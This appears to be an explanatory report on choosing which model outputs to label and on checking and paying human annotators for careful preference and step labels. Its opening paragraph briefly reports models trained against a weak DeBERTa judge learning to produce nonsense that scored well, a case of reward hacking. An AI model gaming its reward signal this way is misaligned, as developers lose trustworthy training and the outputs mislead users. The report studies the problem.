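With GPT-5 mini, a fairly strong judge, random pairs gave higher win rates than the active rule for all three models. With DeBERTa, a much weaker judge, the active rule looks far better, mainly because some of the random runs collapsed as models learned to write nonsense that scored well. One Llama model trained with this judge, asked what naphthalene does, replied that an election hadn't been rigged. The active rule seems to have protected two of the three models from the worst of this, but the random results varied so much that three runs are too few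 to show how reliable the protection is. A better judge would be a more direct remedy.

The researchers' main objection to active selection is that it takes much longer to run. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 with the random one, or about 20 times as long. The extra time matters a great deal when a program supplies the labels at almost no cost, but much less when people supply them. Even if the processor cost $10 an hour, the extra 172 seconds would cost 48 cents, less than one minute of an annotator's time at $30 an hour, and each cycle covers a whole batch of comparisons.

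Melikidze and colleagues had more success with pairs that could differ greatly in quality than with uncertain or random pairs. Their rule selects quite different pairs from a rule based on uncertainty. Suppose a reward model scores answers A, B and C at 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, and each score could be off by 0.5 either way. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a range for the chance that the higher-scoring answer wins.

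| Pair | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 31% | 77% | 46 points |
| B and C | 69% | 94% | 25 points |
| A and C | 73% | 95% | 22 points |

A rule based on uncertainty chooses A and B, which have the widest range. DeltaUCB, one of the paper's rules, chooses A and C, which have the highest possible chance of a clear win. Datasets built this way matched or beat those from older methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Part of the saving comes from the judge seeing only two answers per prompt. The method behind the widely used UltraFeedback dataset has the judge rate four, and picking the true best and worst would mean rating all 30.

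### Why selection helps in some studies and not in others

Selection can only help if random choice wastes labels. Duan and colleagues found that their PRM was already confident about nearly half of the million solutions in the pool, so about half the labels in a random sample would have gone to those. Melikidze and colleagues had answers from 30 models of very different quality, and many of the possible pairs were poor ones. In the DPO experiments, by contrast, all the answers to a prompt came from one small model that was changing as it learned, and Oh and colleagues think almost any pair of them was informative. The same was probably true of the filtered TikTok comments.

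Selection can also reduce variety. A ranking by score may return twenty versions of the same mistake, and labeling the second is less useful than labeling the first. Duan and colleagues report that 100,000 solutions to 100,000 different problems trained a better PRM than the several hundred thousand examples they drew from PRM800K, which cover at most 12,000 problems. They conclude that the variety of problems matters more than the number of step labels. The evidence is weak, since the labels came from different sources and half of the test problems are olympiad problems, which PRM800K doesn't cover. But their conclusion fits the disappointing result for 200 solutions per problem, and it is a reason to limit how many solutions to one problem an annotator sees.

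The rules also differ in whether they use evidence from outside the model that it is wrong. When a solution has a high score but a wrong answer, the model has almost certainly made a mistake, which the label will correct. The DPO rule chose pairs that the model rated very differently, with no such check. If the judge agreed with the model, as it often would, the label changed little. Melikidze and colleagues also chose pairs with large differences, but they used them to train a separate model that hadn't yet learned to tell the answers apart. This may be why similar selection rules led to such different results.

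Which pairs are worth labeling also depends on what the labels will train. Melikidze and colleagues found that uncertain pairs produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs, but a worse chatbot. The large gains at Google DeepMind came from a system with a reward model, and its developers got much weaker results when they updated the language model directly. A reward model has to rank close answers correctly, so it can benefit from labels on them. A chatbot trained directly on pairs learns to imitate one answer and avoid the other, which is of little use when both are equally good.

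Both experiments that compared selected solutions with random ones for step labeling used a model instead of human annotators. A developer who already pays annotators could run the same comparison with people fairly cheaply, by mixing some random solutions in with the selected ones and timing how long each kind takes to label. The developer could then train two small process reward models (PRMs), one on each kind, using labels that took the same number of hours to produce. The random solutions would also reveal mistakes that the selection rule can't find, such as correct steps that the PRM rejects.

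## How to tell whether an annotator is making an effort

Timing shows how long an annotator spent on each label, but not whether they were reading. When annotators label the steps of a solution, a developer can mix in solutions that experts have already marked and compare the labels, as OpenAI did. Preference comparisons are harder to check because careful people may prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two model replies to the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both go from simple platforms to adjustable beds, and neither is obviously better, so nobody can call either choice a mistake.

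A developer can't learn much about individual annotators from the finished model either. Suppose one annotator supplies 2,000 of the 200,000 comparisons in a project and picks at random in 40% of them. Even if every pair had a clearly better answer, only about 400 labels would be wrong, or 0.2% of the project's labels. The developer wouldn't notice the effect and couldn't trace it to one person, since training data often mixes labels from many people with machine labels. But if every annotator worked this way, 20% of the labels would be wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports of noise above that level in many preference datasets, though some of it may be honest disagreement.

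### The attention model

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an annotator's effort with a single number, η (eta), the share of items that the annotator attends to. On those items, the annotator chooses as a randomly picked careful person would. On the rest, the annotator flips a coin. If a share p of careful people prefer answer A, then

P(annotator chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2

If everyone who reads both answers prefers A, a fully attentive annotator always chooses A. An annotator who pays attention 60% of the time and guesses otherwise chooses A 80% of the time on average, which is the 60% plus half of the remaining 40%.

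Suppose careful people split 60 to 40 on a pair. A fully attentive annotator gives the majority answer 60% of the time. An annotator who is attentive 60% of the time and guesses otherwise gives it 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 56% of the time, so the two are almost indistinguishable on such pairs.

A developer needs far fewer answers to check an annotator on unanimous pairs than on 60–40 pairs. On unanimous pairs, a single wrong answer proves a lapse, and the less attentive annotator has a 4% chance of getting 14 in a row right. On 60–40 pairs, the developer would need about 1,650 answers to keep the chances of wrongly passing and wrongly failing an annotator at 5% each.

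### Expert review

The usual check is for a senior annotator or a manager to label a sample of the same items and count how often the two agree. This estimates attention only indirectly, because the expert has tastes too. If the expert chooses A with probability q, then

P(agreement) = 1/2 + 2η × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

On a unanimous pair, an expert with typical tastes again agrees with the fully attentive annotator 100% of the time and with the less attentive one 80% of the time. On a 60–40 pair, those rates are 52% and 51.2%, and telling the two annotators apart would take about 42,000 reviewed pairs.

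Checking annotators against an expert can even make a less attentive annotator look better than an attentive one. Suppose the expert picks the shorter answer 80% of the time, while annotators who pay full attention pick it only 30% of the time. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert in 38% of cases and a less attentive one in 43%, so the developer would reprimand the attentive annotator.

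Real datasets contain both clear and close pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues took four such datasets and calculated how many items would have to be reviewed to tell a fully attentive annotator from a less attentive one. In three of the datasets, it took between 100 and 500 items to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. It took far fewer in the fourth, a Skywork collection in which most pairs have a clear winner. If an annotator makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly review could involve checking several hundred, and the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

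These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes the reviewer knows exactly how careful people would split on each pair. They are also uncertain because the researchers estimated those splits from reward models and ratings of the answers, rather than asking many people to judge the same pair.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing the annotator some items a second time and counting how often the two answers match. The annotator then serves as their own expert. If a fully attentive person changes their answer with probability δ/2, the formula becomes

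P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

The share of people who prefer A doesn't affect the result, so a pair that divides the public can work as well as one on which everyone agrees. The table compares the checks, and its last column gives the approximate number of items needed to keep the chance of either kind of wrong verdict at 5% or less.

| Compared with | Fully attentive | 60% attentive | Items needed |
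|---|---|---|---|
| An answer everyone gives | 100% | 80% | 14 |
| The majority answer on 60–40 pairs | 60% | 56% | 1,650 |
| A typical expert's answer on 60–40 pairs | 52% | 51.2% | 42,000 |
| The annotator's earlier answer, if careful people never change theirs | 100% | 80% | 14 |
| The annotator's earlier answer, if careful people change one in ten | 90% | 74% | 60 |

In simulations, repeated questions did better than the best possible expert review over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with many close calls. But the researchers assumed values for δ rather than measuring it. Someone who reads both histories of the bed on Monday and again on Thursday might well choose differently. If attentive people decided such pairs afresh each time, with a 60% chance of choosing A, they would match their own earlier answers only 52% of the time, no more often than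 they would match the expert's. The method therefore depends on each person having stable preferences, even when people disagree with one another.

The formula also relies on the annotator attending to both showings of an item or to neither. If attention to each showing were independent, the annotator who attends 60% of the time would give matching labels 68% of the time, and the formula would put their attention at 36%. This underestimate matters little for spotting careless annotators, but it matters a lot if it affects their pay.

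A more serious weakness is that annotators can be consistent without reading. Someone who always clicks the first answer will match their earlier choice unless the developer swaps the order the second time, and someone who always picks the longer answer will match even then. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes chose at random and sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. A repeat check would reveal the random choices, but the deliberately bad ones could be as consistent as a careful annotator's.

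### Golden questions

A golden question, a question with a known answer, would quickly expose an annotator who deliberately answers wrongly. It is also the cheapest check, because the same set of questions works for every annotator. An annotator's score on these questions directly estimates their attention if the questions have two properties. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives both properties from a model of the annotator's incentives.

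A golden question must have a nearly certain answer, for the reason given in the worked example. It must also look like ordinary work, or annotators will concentrate on the golden questions and put little effort into the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

They find candidate test questions with a reward model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. The pairs with probabilities furthest from 50% become the candidates. They tested this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded one for over 90% of the pairs in the tenth it was most certain about. Some answer keys could still be wrong, which would penalise attentive annotators, so they suggest that human experts review the candidates before anyone uses them.

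Earlier human labels can serve the same purpose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a study of what people said about COVID vaccination, in which the researchers took four test questions from quotes that earlier annotators had labelled with very high agreement. Several people must label the items first, but the method doesn't depend on a reward model being right.

However, a golden question can be too easy to expose annotators who skim, as many do. The coin-flip model doesn't cover them, because it assumes an annotator either reads an item or doesn't. Liu, Cai and colleagues give a second model that fits skimming better, in which low effort shrinks the difference an annotator perceives between two answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator making half the effort would treat a gap of 4 points between the answers' hidden scores as a gap of 2.

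On pairs where careful people choose the better answer 99.99% of the time, the half-effort annotator still gets it right 99% of the time, and catching them reliably would take about 300 questions. On pairs where careful people agree 92% of the time, the half-effort annotator is right 77% of the time, and about 60 questions are enough. The most certain pairs are therefore best for catching people who don't read at all, while slightly harder ones are better for catching people who skim.

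### The experiment on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their golden questions with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Each annotator saw nine requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, many of them for help with something harmful, and picked the safer of two replies to each. Two of the nine were golden questions, and annotators who answered both correctly received a bonus worth half their fixed payment. The researchers told annotators in the task description that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

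The researchers used the Skywork reward model to pick the two golden questions. A second reward model, trained on this dataset, gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99% in both. The researchers drew the other seven pairs at random from fairly clear ones, where a reward model gave the recorded human choice a probability above 90%, so that they could treat that choice as correct.

Half the annotators got the golden questions unchanged. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence identifying the question as an attention check and stating which response to select. Survey researchers have long used such instructed checks.

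| Accuracy on the seven other questions | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better. If each of the seven questions had only one reasonable answer, the attention model would estimate attention at about 62% for annotators who failed a golden question and about 84% for those who passed.

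The advantage over instructed checks is only 4 percentage points, though, or less than a third of a question per person. If ten of the 45 annotators in each condition had failed, chance alone could easily have moved either gap by 5 points. Two golden questions are also too few to judge an annotator, since a person who attends 60% of the time has a 64% chance of passing both.

The instructed checks could also misjudge effort. In one of the two, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad through social media. Response 1 advises against it, and Response 2 explains how to do it. The added sentence told annotators to select Response 2, although the general instructions asked for the safer reply. An annotator could compare the replies carefully and still fail by missing that sentence. Another could pass without reading either reply by looking only for the words "attention check".

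Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that golden questions also affect how carefully people work. The gaps can't establish this, because they show only which annotators were more accurate, and both conditions offered the same bonus.

### Good for checking, poor for training

The pairs that make the best golden questions are nearly useless as training data because the reward model already predicts the answers. When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.99%, a correct label shifts the model's scores only one five-thousandth as far as a label on a pair it rates 50/50. A developer who mixes 50 golden questions into 1,000 comparisons therefore spends about 5% of the annotator's paid time on labels that add almost nothing to training.

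Exposing careless annotators early can save money. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) recruited annotators online to judge whether "they" meant one person or several. The researchers had to pay all 41 annotators but discarded the answers of 23, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students did more accurate work and cost $68.75 for the same number of examples.

Selecting informative items makes golden questions easier to spot. If a developer uses active learning to remove every easy pair from the ordinary work, the golden questions will be the only easy ones left. Annotators may notice, and even if they don't, someone who chooses correctly between a warning and instructions for harassment may not bother to compare two similar histories of the bed. Mixing in some randomly chosen pairs would hide the golden questions better, but the developer would also collect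 more labels with little training value.

Step labels offer a way around this because a mathematical error can be certain without being obvious. The problem about Alice and Bob's bags of balls has a definite correct count, yet OpenAI's PRM accepted a wrong one. A planted solution with an error like that looks like ordinary work and tests the skill the developer is paying for. But a hard-working annotator may also miss the error, so a failure could be due to a lack of skill rather than a lack of effort. To measure effort, a developer needs errors that any competent annotator will find by reading every step.

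### Annotators who ask a language model

Some annotators have a chatbot do the work. The attention model doesn't cover them, because a chatbot's answers are far from random. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on a text-summarising task had used a language model. The task was run on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that the rate of suspected language model use depends heavily on where people are recruited. In July and August 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using a language model, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

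These figures come from written answers, where a language model saves the most effort, and may not carry over to choosing between two replies. They also depend on the method. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific surveys admitted using a language model, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used one for open-ended questions. Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers online, 44 had noticed some that came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with over five years' experience of such studies. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

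In September 2026, Cox reported that firms supplying annotators to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI. One contractor said that people "are let go for it all the time". Internal instructions told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Reviewers were also told not to explain their suspicions to annotators, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Warning signs included repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work.

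Speed may be a poor clue that someone used a language model to answer, and other signs worked better. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model answers, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected users tended to take longer, although the difference could be due to chance.

| | Suspected users | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 607 seconds | 372 seconds |
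| Average mouse clicks | about 70 | about 70 |
| Passed a comprehension question | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| Used more than one word for the shape of a red ball | 41.3% | 5.9% |

The comprehension result is surprising because leading chatbots answered the same question correctly. Xu and Malkin think that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Golden questions would catch annotators who do this.

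Copying and pasting was the most useful evidence. The researchers flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every written question. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. In a preference comparison, however, an annotator can use a chatbot without copying or pasting anything, by photographing the screen, asking which reply is better and clicking on it.

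None of the usual checks works well against an annotator who copies every label from a chatbot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels from language models, researchers' own annotators and people recruited online, using tasks from 14 published papers. On both easy and hard tasks, language models agreed with the researchers' annotators about as often as those annotators agreed with one another. People recruited online agreed with the researchers' annotators less often. An expert reviewer might therefore rate a copied label above an honest one. A chatbot will also usually give the same answer to a repeated question, and it will probably get golden questions right if a developer chose them because a reward model is certain of the answer.

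*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs only the labels. The developer has a language model label the same items and then looks for agreement between annotators that the model's labels can't explain.

Suppose the developer's model prefers A in every pair in a group. Two careful annotators each choose A in 70% of the pairs and tend to choose B in the same ones, so they agree on 80% of the pairs. When the developer compares their answers on different pairs from the group, the answers match only 58% of the time, as they would by chance. The annotators' score is the difference, 22 points. An annotator who copies the model chooses A every time, so their answers match another annotator's equally often on the same pair and on different pairs, and they score zero.

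| | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful annotators | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| One careful, one copying | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Two copying | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Someone who looked only at agreement on the same pair would rank the two copiers highest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons from Prolific, replacing some annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often a genuine annotator scored above a cheat, where 50% is no better than guessing. Their method averaged 85%, and the four alternatives averaged between 65% and 70%. In the worst tenth of the simulated groups, the alternatives fell to 45% or lower, so they ranked cheats above genuine annotators more often than not.

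The method works best if the developer guesses which model the cheats are using, because if they use a different one, some of the agreement between them remains unexplained. An annotator who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer could also defeat the method, though that takes more effort than doing the job. The test used GPT-4 and weaker models. As models get better at predicting what careful people will choose, honest annotators will have less unexplained agreement from which to earn a score.

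A developer could also plant items that current chatbots get wrong and careful people get right. Convincing solutions that contain a known error and reach a wrong answer are obvious candidates, but the developer would have to keep testing them on new models and replace those that every model now gets right.

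## Paying for careful work

A developer that can check how carefully annotators work can make their pay depend on the result. Economists study this kind of arrangement with a principal-agent model, in which a principal pays an agent whose effort the principal can't see. Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the model to preference comparisons, where attention, η, is again the share of items the annotator attends to.

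### What the payer and the annotator want

The model has one formula for each side:

payer's gain = V(η) − w

annotator's gain = u(w) − C(η)

Here w is the pay, V(η) is the value to the payer of labels made with attention η, u(w) is the value of the money to the annotator, and C(η) is the effort that attention takes from the annotator. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that each increase in attention adds less value for the payer than the last and takes more effort from the annotator, so going from 95% to 96% takes more effort than going from 50% to 51%.

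The payer chooses how to set w but can't choose η, and so faces two constraints. Under the participation constraint, the job must be at least as good as the annotator's outside option, U₀:

average of u(w) − C(η) ≥ U₀

Under the incentive constraint, the annotator picks whichever η makes the average of u(w) − C(η) largest, given the contract.

Suppose an annotator makes 1,000 comparisons a week and has an outside option worth $500. Working at attention level η costs the annotator 125η² dollars a week, which is $45 at 60% attention, $80 at 80% and $125 at 100%. Raising attention from 80% to 81% would make the labels worth $2 more to the payer and cost the annotator about $2 more. Another point of attention is worth more than it costs only until attention reaches 80%.

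The ideal arrangement is then 80% attention for $580, which a payer who could observe attention would offer. If the payer can't observe attention and pays $580 regardless, the annotator has no financial reason to read anything, since clicking at random earns the same money and saves $80 of effort.

### A bonus or a rising rate

Now suppose the payer hides 100 golden questions in the week's work. The annotator gets each one right with probability (1 + η)/2, which is 90% at the ideal level of attention. The payer offers $456 plus a $130 bonus for getting at least 85 of them right. Assume for now that the annotator cares only about average pay.

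| Attention | Chance of the bonus | Average pay | Cost of effort | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost 0% | $456 | $0 | $456 |
| 60% | 13% | $473 | $45 | $428 |
| 70% | 57% | $530 | $61 | $469 |
| 80% | 96% | $581 | $80 | $501 |
| 90% | almost 100% | $586 | $101 | $485 |
| 100% | 100% | $586 | $125 | $461 |

Here the annotator does best by attending to 80% of the items, which leaves $501, slightly more than the outside option. With a bonus of only $50, attending to 80% would leave $424, less than the $456 from clicking at random.

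The payer could instead offer $220 plus $4 for every percentage point of golden questions answered correctly. Each extra percentage point of attention raises the expected score by half a point, which is worth $2, so the annotator again stops at 80% attention and earns $580 on average.

The two contracts differ in how much luck affects pay. The table shows the standard deviation of weekly pay, roughly how far it typically is from its average, for an annotator with 80% attention. The bonus and pass mark in each row are set so that 80% is the annotator's best choice.

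| Golden questions | Rising rate | Bonus | Terms of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $24 | $37 | $124 for 21 right |
| 100 | $12 | $25 | $130 for 85 right |
| 400 | $6 | $16 | $111 for 348 right |

Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the payer has to offer a little more on average to make up for it. This extra pay is roughly proportional to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Each time the number of golden questions quadruples, the variance falls to a quarter under the rising rate, but only to a little under half under the bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove the general version. With n checked items, the payer's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to

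1/n for the rising rate

1/√(n log n) for the bonus

They also prove that no other contract can improve on the 1/n rate, although another might have a smaller shortfall at any given n.

Adding golden questions improves the bonus slowly because annotators adjust to the more accurate check. If the payer used 400 golden questions but left the pass mark at 85%, an annotator with 80% attention would be almost certain to pass. The annotator could then cut attention to about 77%, because the effort saved would outweigh the small added risk of failing. To restore 80% attention, the payer has to raise the pass mark, which makes failure more likely again.

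Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) found that the shortfall of a bonus contract shrinks exponentially with n, much faster than either rate above. They assumed that the agent chooses from a few fixed levels of effort. If the annotator in the example could choose only 60% or 80%, a pass mark of 85% would separate the two levels more reliably as questions were added. The payer would need a bonus of only $42 with 100 questions and $35 with 400, and the standard deviation of pay would fall from $8 to less than $1. This works because the annotator cannot reduce effort slightly, to 77% for example. Real annotators can skim one more item or one fewer, so the slower rate is probably more realistic.

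The difference between the contracts is small in dollars, though. Economists often approximate the extra pay needed to make up for uncertain pay as half the variance times a measure of risk aversion. With a relative risk aversion of 2, weekly pay of $580 and 100 golden questions, an annotator would need about $1.10 extra a week under the bonus and 25 cents under the rising rate. Answering those questions takes a tenth of the annotator's week, which costs the payer $58.

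The quality of the check matters far more. Suppose the payer replaced the golden questions with expert review of pairs on which careful people split 60 to 40. Full attention barely raises agreement with the expert on such pairs, so the payer would have to pay $100 per percentage point of agreement to keep attention at 80%. With 100 reviewed pairs, the standard deviation of weekly pay would be about $500. No sensible annotator would accept pay that variable, and adjusting the contract would not fix the problem.

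### Risk, hidden costs, trust and reputation

If annotators didn't mind risk, a single golden question would be enough. The payer could offer $620 for a right answer and $220 for a wrong one, which averages $580 at 80% attention. But many people do mind risk. Herbst (2025), in *Insurance and Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, offered data-entry workers on Prolific a choice between fixed pay and pay for output, and estimated that 61% would accept lower average earnings for a fixed wage.

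The payer also has to know what attention costs the annotator. If the cost in the example were a quarter higher, the $4 rate would produce only 64% attention. The annotator would be left with $484, less than the outside option, and would probably quit. If the cost were a fifth lower, the same rate would produce full attention, more than the payer wanted to pay for. A company that hires thousands of people at one rate will get too little attention from some and more than it wants from others.

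Annotators have to trust the payer too. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, add the worker's own beliefs to the model:

worker's gain = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, q is the quality of the work, and c(q) is the cost of producing it. The two probabilities are the worker's estimates of how likely work of that quality is to earn each payment. An annotator who thinks there is only an 80% chance that the payer will honour the $4 rate will treat it as $3.20 and choose 64% attention. An honest payer with a poor reputation would therefore get less careful work for the same money.

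The basic model also leaves out how work on one task affects a worker's access to later ones. On Mechanical Turk, a rejected task earns nothing and lowers the worker's approval rating, which many clients use to decide who may see their tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that workers spend about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks to qualify for better ones. It also reports, from tests on two language tasks, that clients could reduce this burden and still collect good data.

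The payer can replace the bonus with a job worth keeping. Suppose the payer offers a flat $630 a week, $50 more than the minimum the annotator would accept for working at 80% attention, and a week of random clicking carries a 20% risk of removal. With 20 weeks left in the project, removal would cost the annotator $1,000, so the expected loss from a week of random clicking is $200, more than the $80 of effort saved. Under the contracts in the tables, removal costs the annotator almost nothing because they could do equally well elsewhere.

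### Experiments on pay and quality

In the best-known early experiment, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people completed more tasks when each one paid more, but the quality of their work didn't improve. The experiment used traffic camera images on a website modelled on Mechanical Turk, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. People who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to do better work. Paying only for completed bundles of tasks produced better work for less money than paying for each task.

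Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the two best incentives each added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08. One of the two penalized workers whose answers differed from other people's. That would be a poor rule for preference comparisons because careful people often disagree, and an annotator could avoid the penalty by guessing the popular answer. Bonuses for good work had little effect, but they were only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents.

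Ho and colleagues offered much larger bonuses, usually $1 on a base of 50 cents, and tested them on four tasks on Mechanical Turk. They also checked whether workers on flat pay who took longer did better work.

| Task | Workers | Each extra minute on flat pay | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos | 1,000 | 0.42 more typos | 1.3 more typos |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 invited | 0.17 more right answers | More right answers than any other payment |
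| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No clear link | No clear effect |

In the typo task, workers earned the $1 bonus if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Workers found 1.3 more typos with this bonus, and the same was true when everyone received the extra dollar regardless of performance. The conditional bonus raised average pay to 97 cents, at a cost of 36 cents for each additional typo, while paying everyone the dollar raised it to $1.50, at a cost of 77 cents for each additional typo.

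Ho and colleagues think a guaranteed dollar made workers more careful because they still feared rejection, and feared it more when more money was at stake. When the researchers promised payment to anyone who found at least one typo, workers on the base payment found 1.5 fewer typos. This may also explain why Mason and Watts saw no gain in quality from higher pay. In most of the earlier studies, the tasks were easy or the instructions may have made the required standard clear, so workers had less reason to fear rejection.

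Results from a follow-up that varied the pass mark and the bonus amount fit the bonus example fairly well. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each additional dollar of bonus was associated with workers finding 1.4 more typos. Pass marks of 25% and 75% both seemed to help, although the evidence for 25% was weaker. A pass mark of 100% didn't clearly help, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers told to find at least 5 typos found 1.9 fewer than those told to find 25% of what others had found, although 25% of 20 typos is also 5. Workers given the low number seem to have realized how little was enough.

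The two transcription tasks show the limits of bonuses. Workers on flat pay got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, which left little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the spoken words right, but a bonus didn't help them understand an unfamiliar accent. A bonus might or might not improve step labelling. It may persuade an annotator to read every line of a proof, but it won't help someone who doesn't know which cases the proof needs. Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial on flat pay to see whether people who take longer do better. A developer could run this trial with golden questions before spending anything on bonuses. The result is only a guide, because slower annotators may also be more skilled.

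Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from an IQ test. Paying too much hurt performance, as did paying too little, while putting workers' reputations at risk for wrong answers improved it.
- *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* reports that performance pay strongly increased the quantity of work, with no difference between high and low rates. Telling workers beforehand that they were expected to do well reduced their output by about 5%.

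Researchers still mostly guess how much to pay for careful work. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, found that 41 mentioned only a base payment and 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus. Researchers who offered a bonus generally set its maximum by rule of thumb.

None of these experiments involved step labels or comparisons of chatbot answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues used comparisons in their Prolific test of golden questions, but they offered everyone the same bonus.

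### Hourly pay or pay per task

Pay per task rewards working faster, while hourly pay rewards working longer. Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared these types of pay in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, using a task that volunteers had been doing for an astronomy project. Workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and drew boxes around dips that might be caused by a passing planet. The researchers added artificial dips to some graphs so they could check the answers. They randomly assigned 356 people on Mechanical Turk to be paid by the minute, by the graph or by the box, and adjusted the rates so that hourly earnings were similar.

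| Paid by | Seconds per graph | Cost per graph | Boxes that were right | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 35 | 4.6 cents | 71% | 50% |
| Graph | 21 | 3.3 cents | 66% | 45% |
| Box | 28 | 3.7 cents | 64% | 49% |

People paid by the minute were the most accurate, but each graph cost 40% more than when people were paid by the graph. For the same money, a buyer paying by the graph could have had many of the graphs checked twice. People paid by the box drew about 40% more boxes than the other two groups. Mao and colleagues suggest that paying by the box may lead people to "see" more dips without meaning to cheat. Paying annotators for each error they report would carry the same risk.

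Most workers did honest work, even though nobody's pay depended on accuracy. Purely selfish workers would have clicked through graphs, covered them in boxes or sat idle. A few rules prevented the worst of this, including a minimum of five seconds per graph and a limit of three minutes without activity. Workers paid by the minute were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the other groups. Many workers stopped early because they weren't sure their work was good enough, and some of them feared rejection.

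Fixed pay reduced output by about 6% in Herbst's experiment. The 3,030 participants had five minutes to type out handwritten sentences. Most could choose between 3 cents per correct sentence and a fixed amount, which ranged from $1.20 to $21 an hour depending on the group. After they chose, Herbst raised the pay of half of those who had accepted lower fixed offers to match the highest offer.

The surprise raise made no measurable difference to output, unlike the unconditional dollar in the typo task. This may be because the typing task always lasted five minutes, so workers could not respond by spending more time on it.

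The choice of contract also sorted people by ability. Among workers raised to $21 an hour, those who had accepted less than $3 typed $5.65 worth of sentences an hour, and those who had accepted $10.80 or more typed $7.47 worth. Workers who turned down even the high offers typed $8.86 worth. A company that offers a low hourly rate will therefore tend to get slower workers, and it can't tell from their effort alone how much of the shortfall comes from the contract.

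A 6% loss of output is acceptable in annotation work if hourly pay makes people more careful. In Herbst's experiment, a program checked each sentence and people were paid only for correct ones, so they earned nothing for mistakes made by rushing. When the car-glass company Safelite switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen, productivity rose by 44%, but the company also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work. A wrong step label usually goes unnoticed, and an annotator paid per label earns as much for it as for a right one. Pay per task is therefore safer for arithmetic with known answers than for proofs, unless the payer also checks a good share of the work.

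### The incentives that annotators describe

Annotators' incentives also come from time limits, scoring systems and the risk of losing the job. The CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

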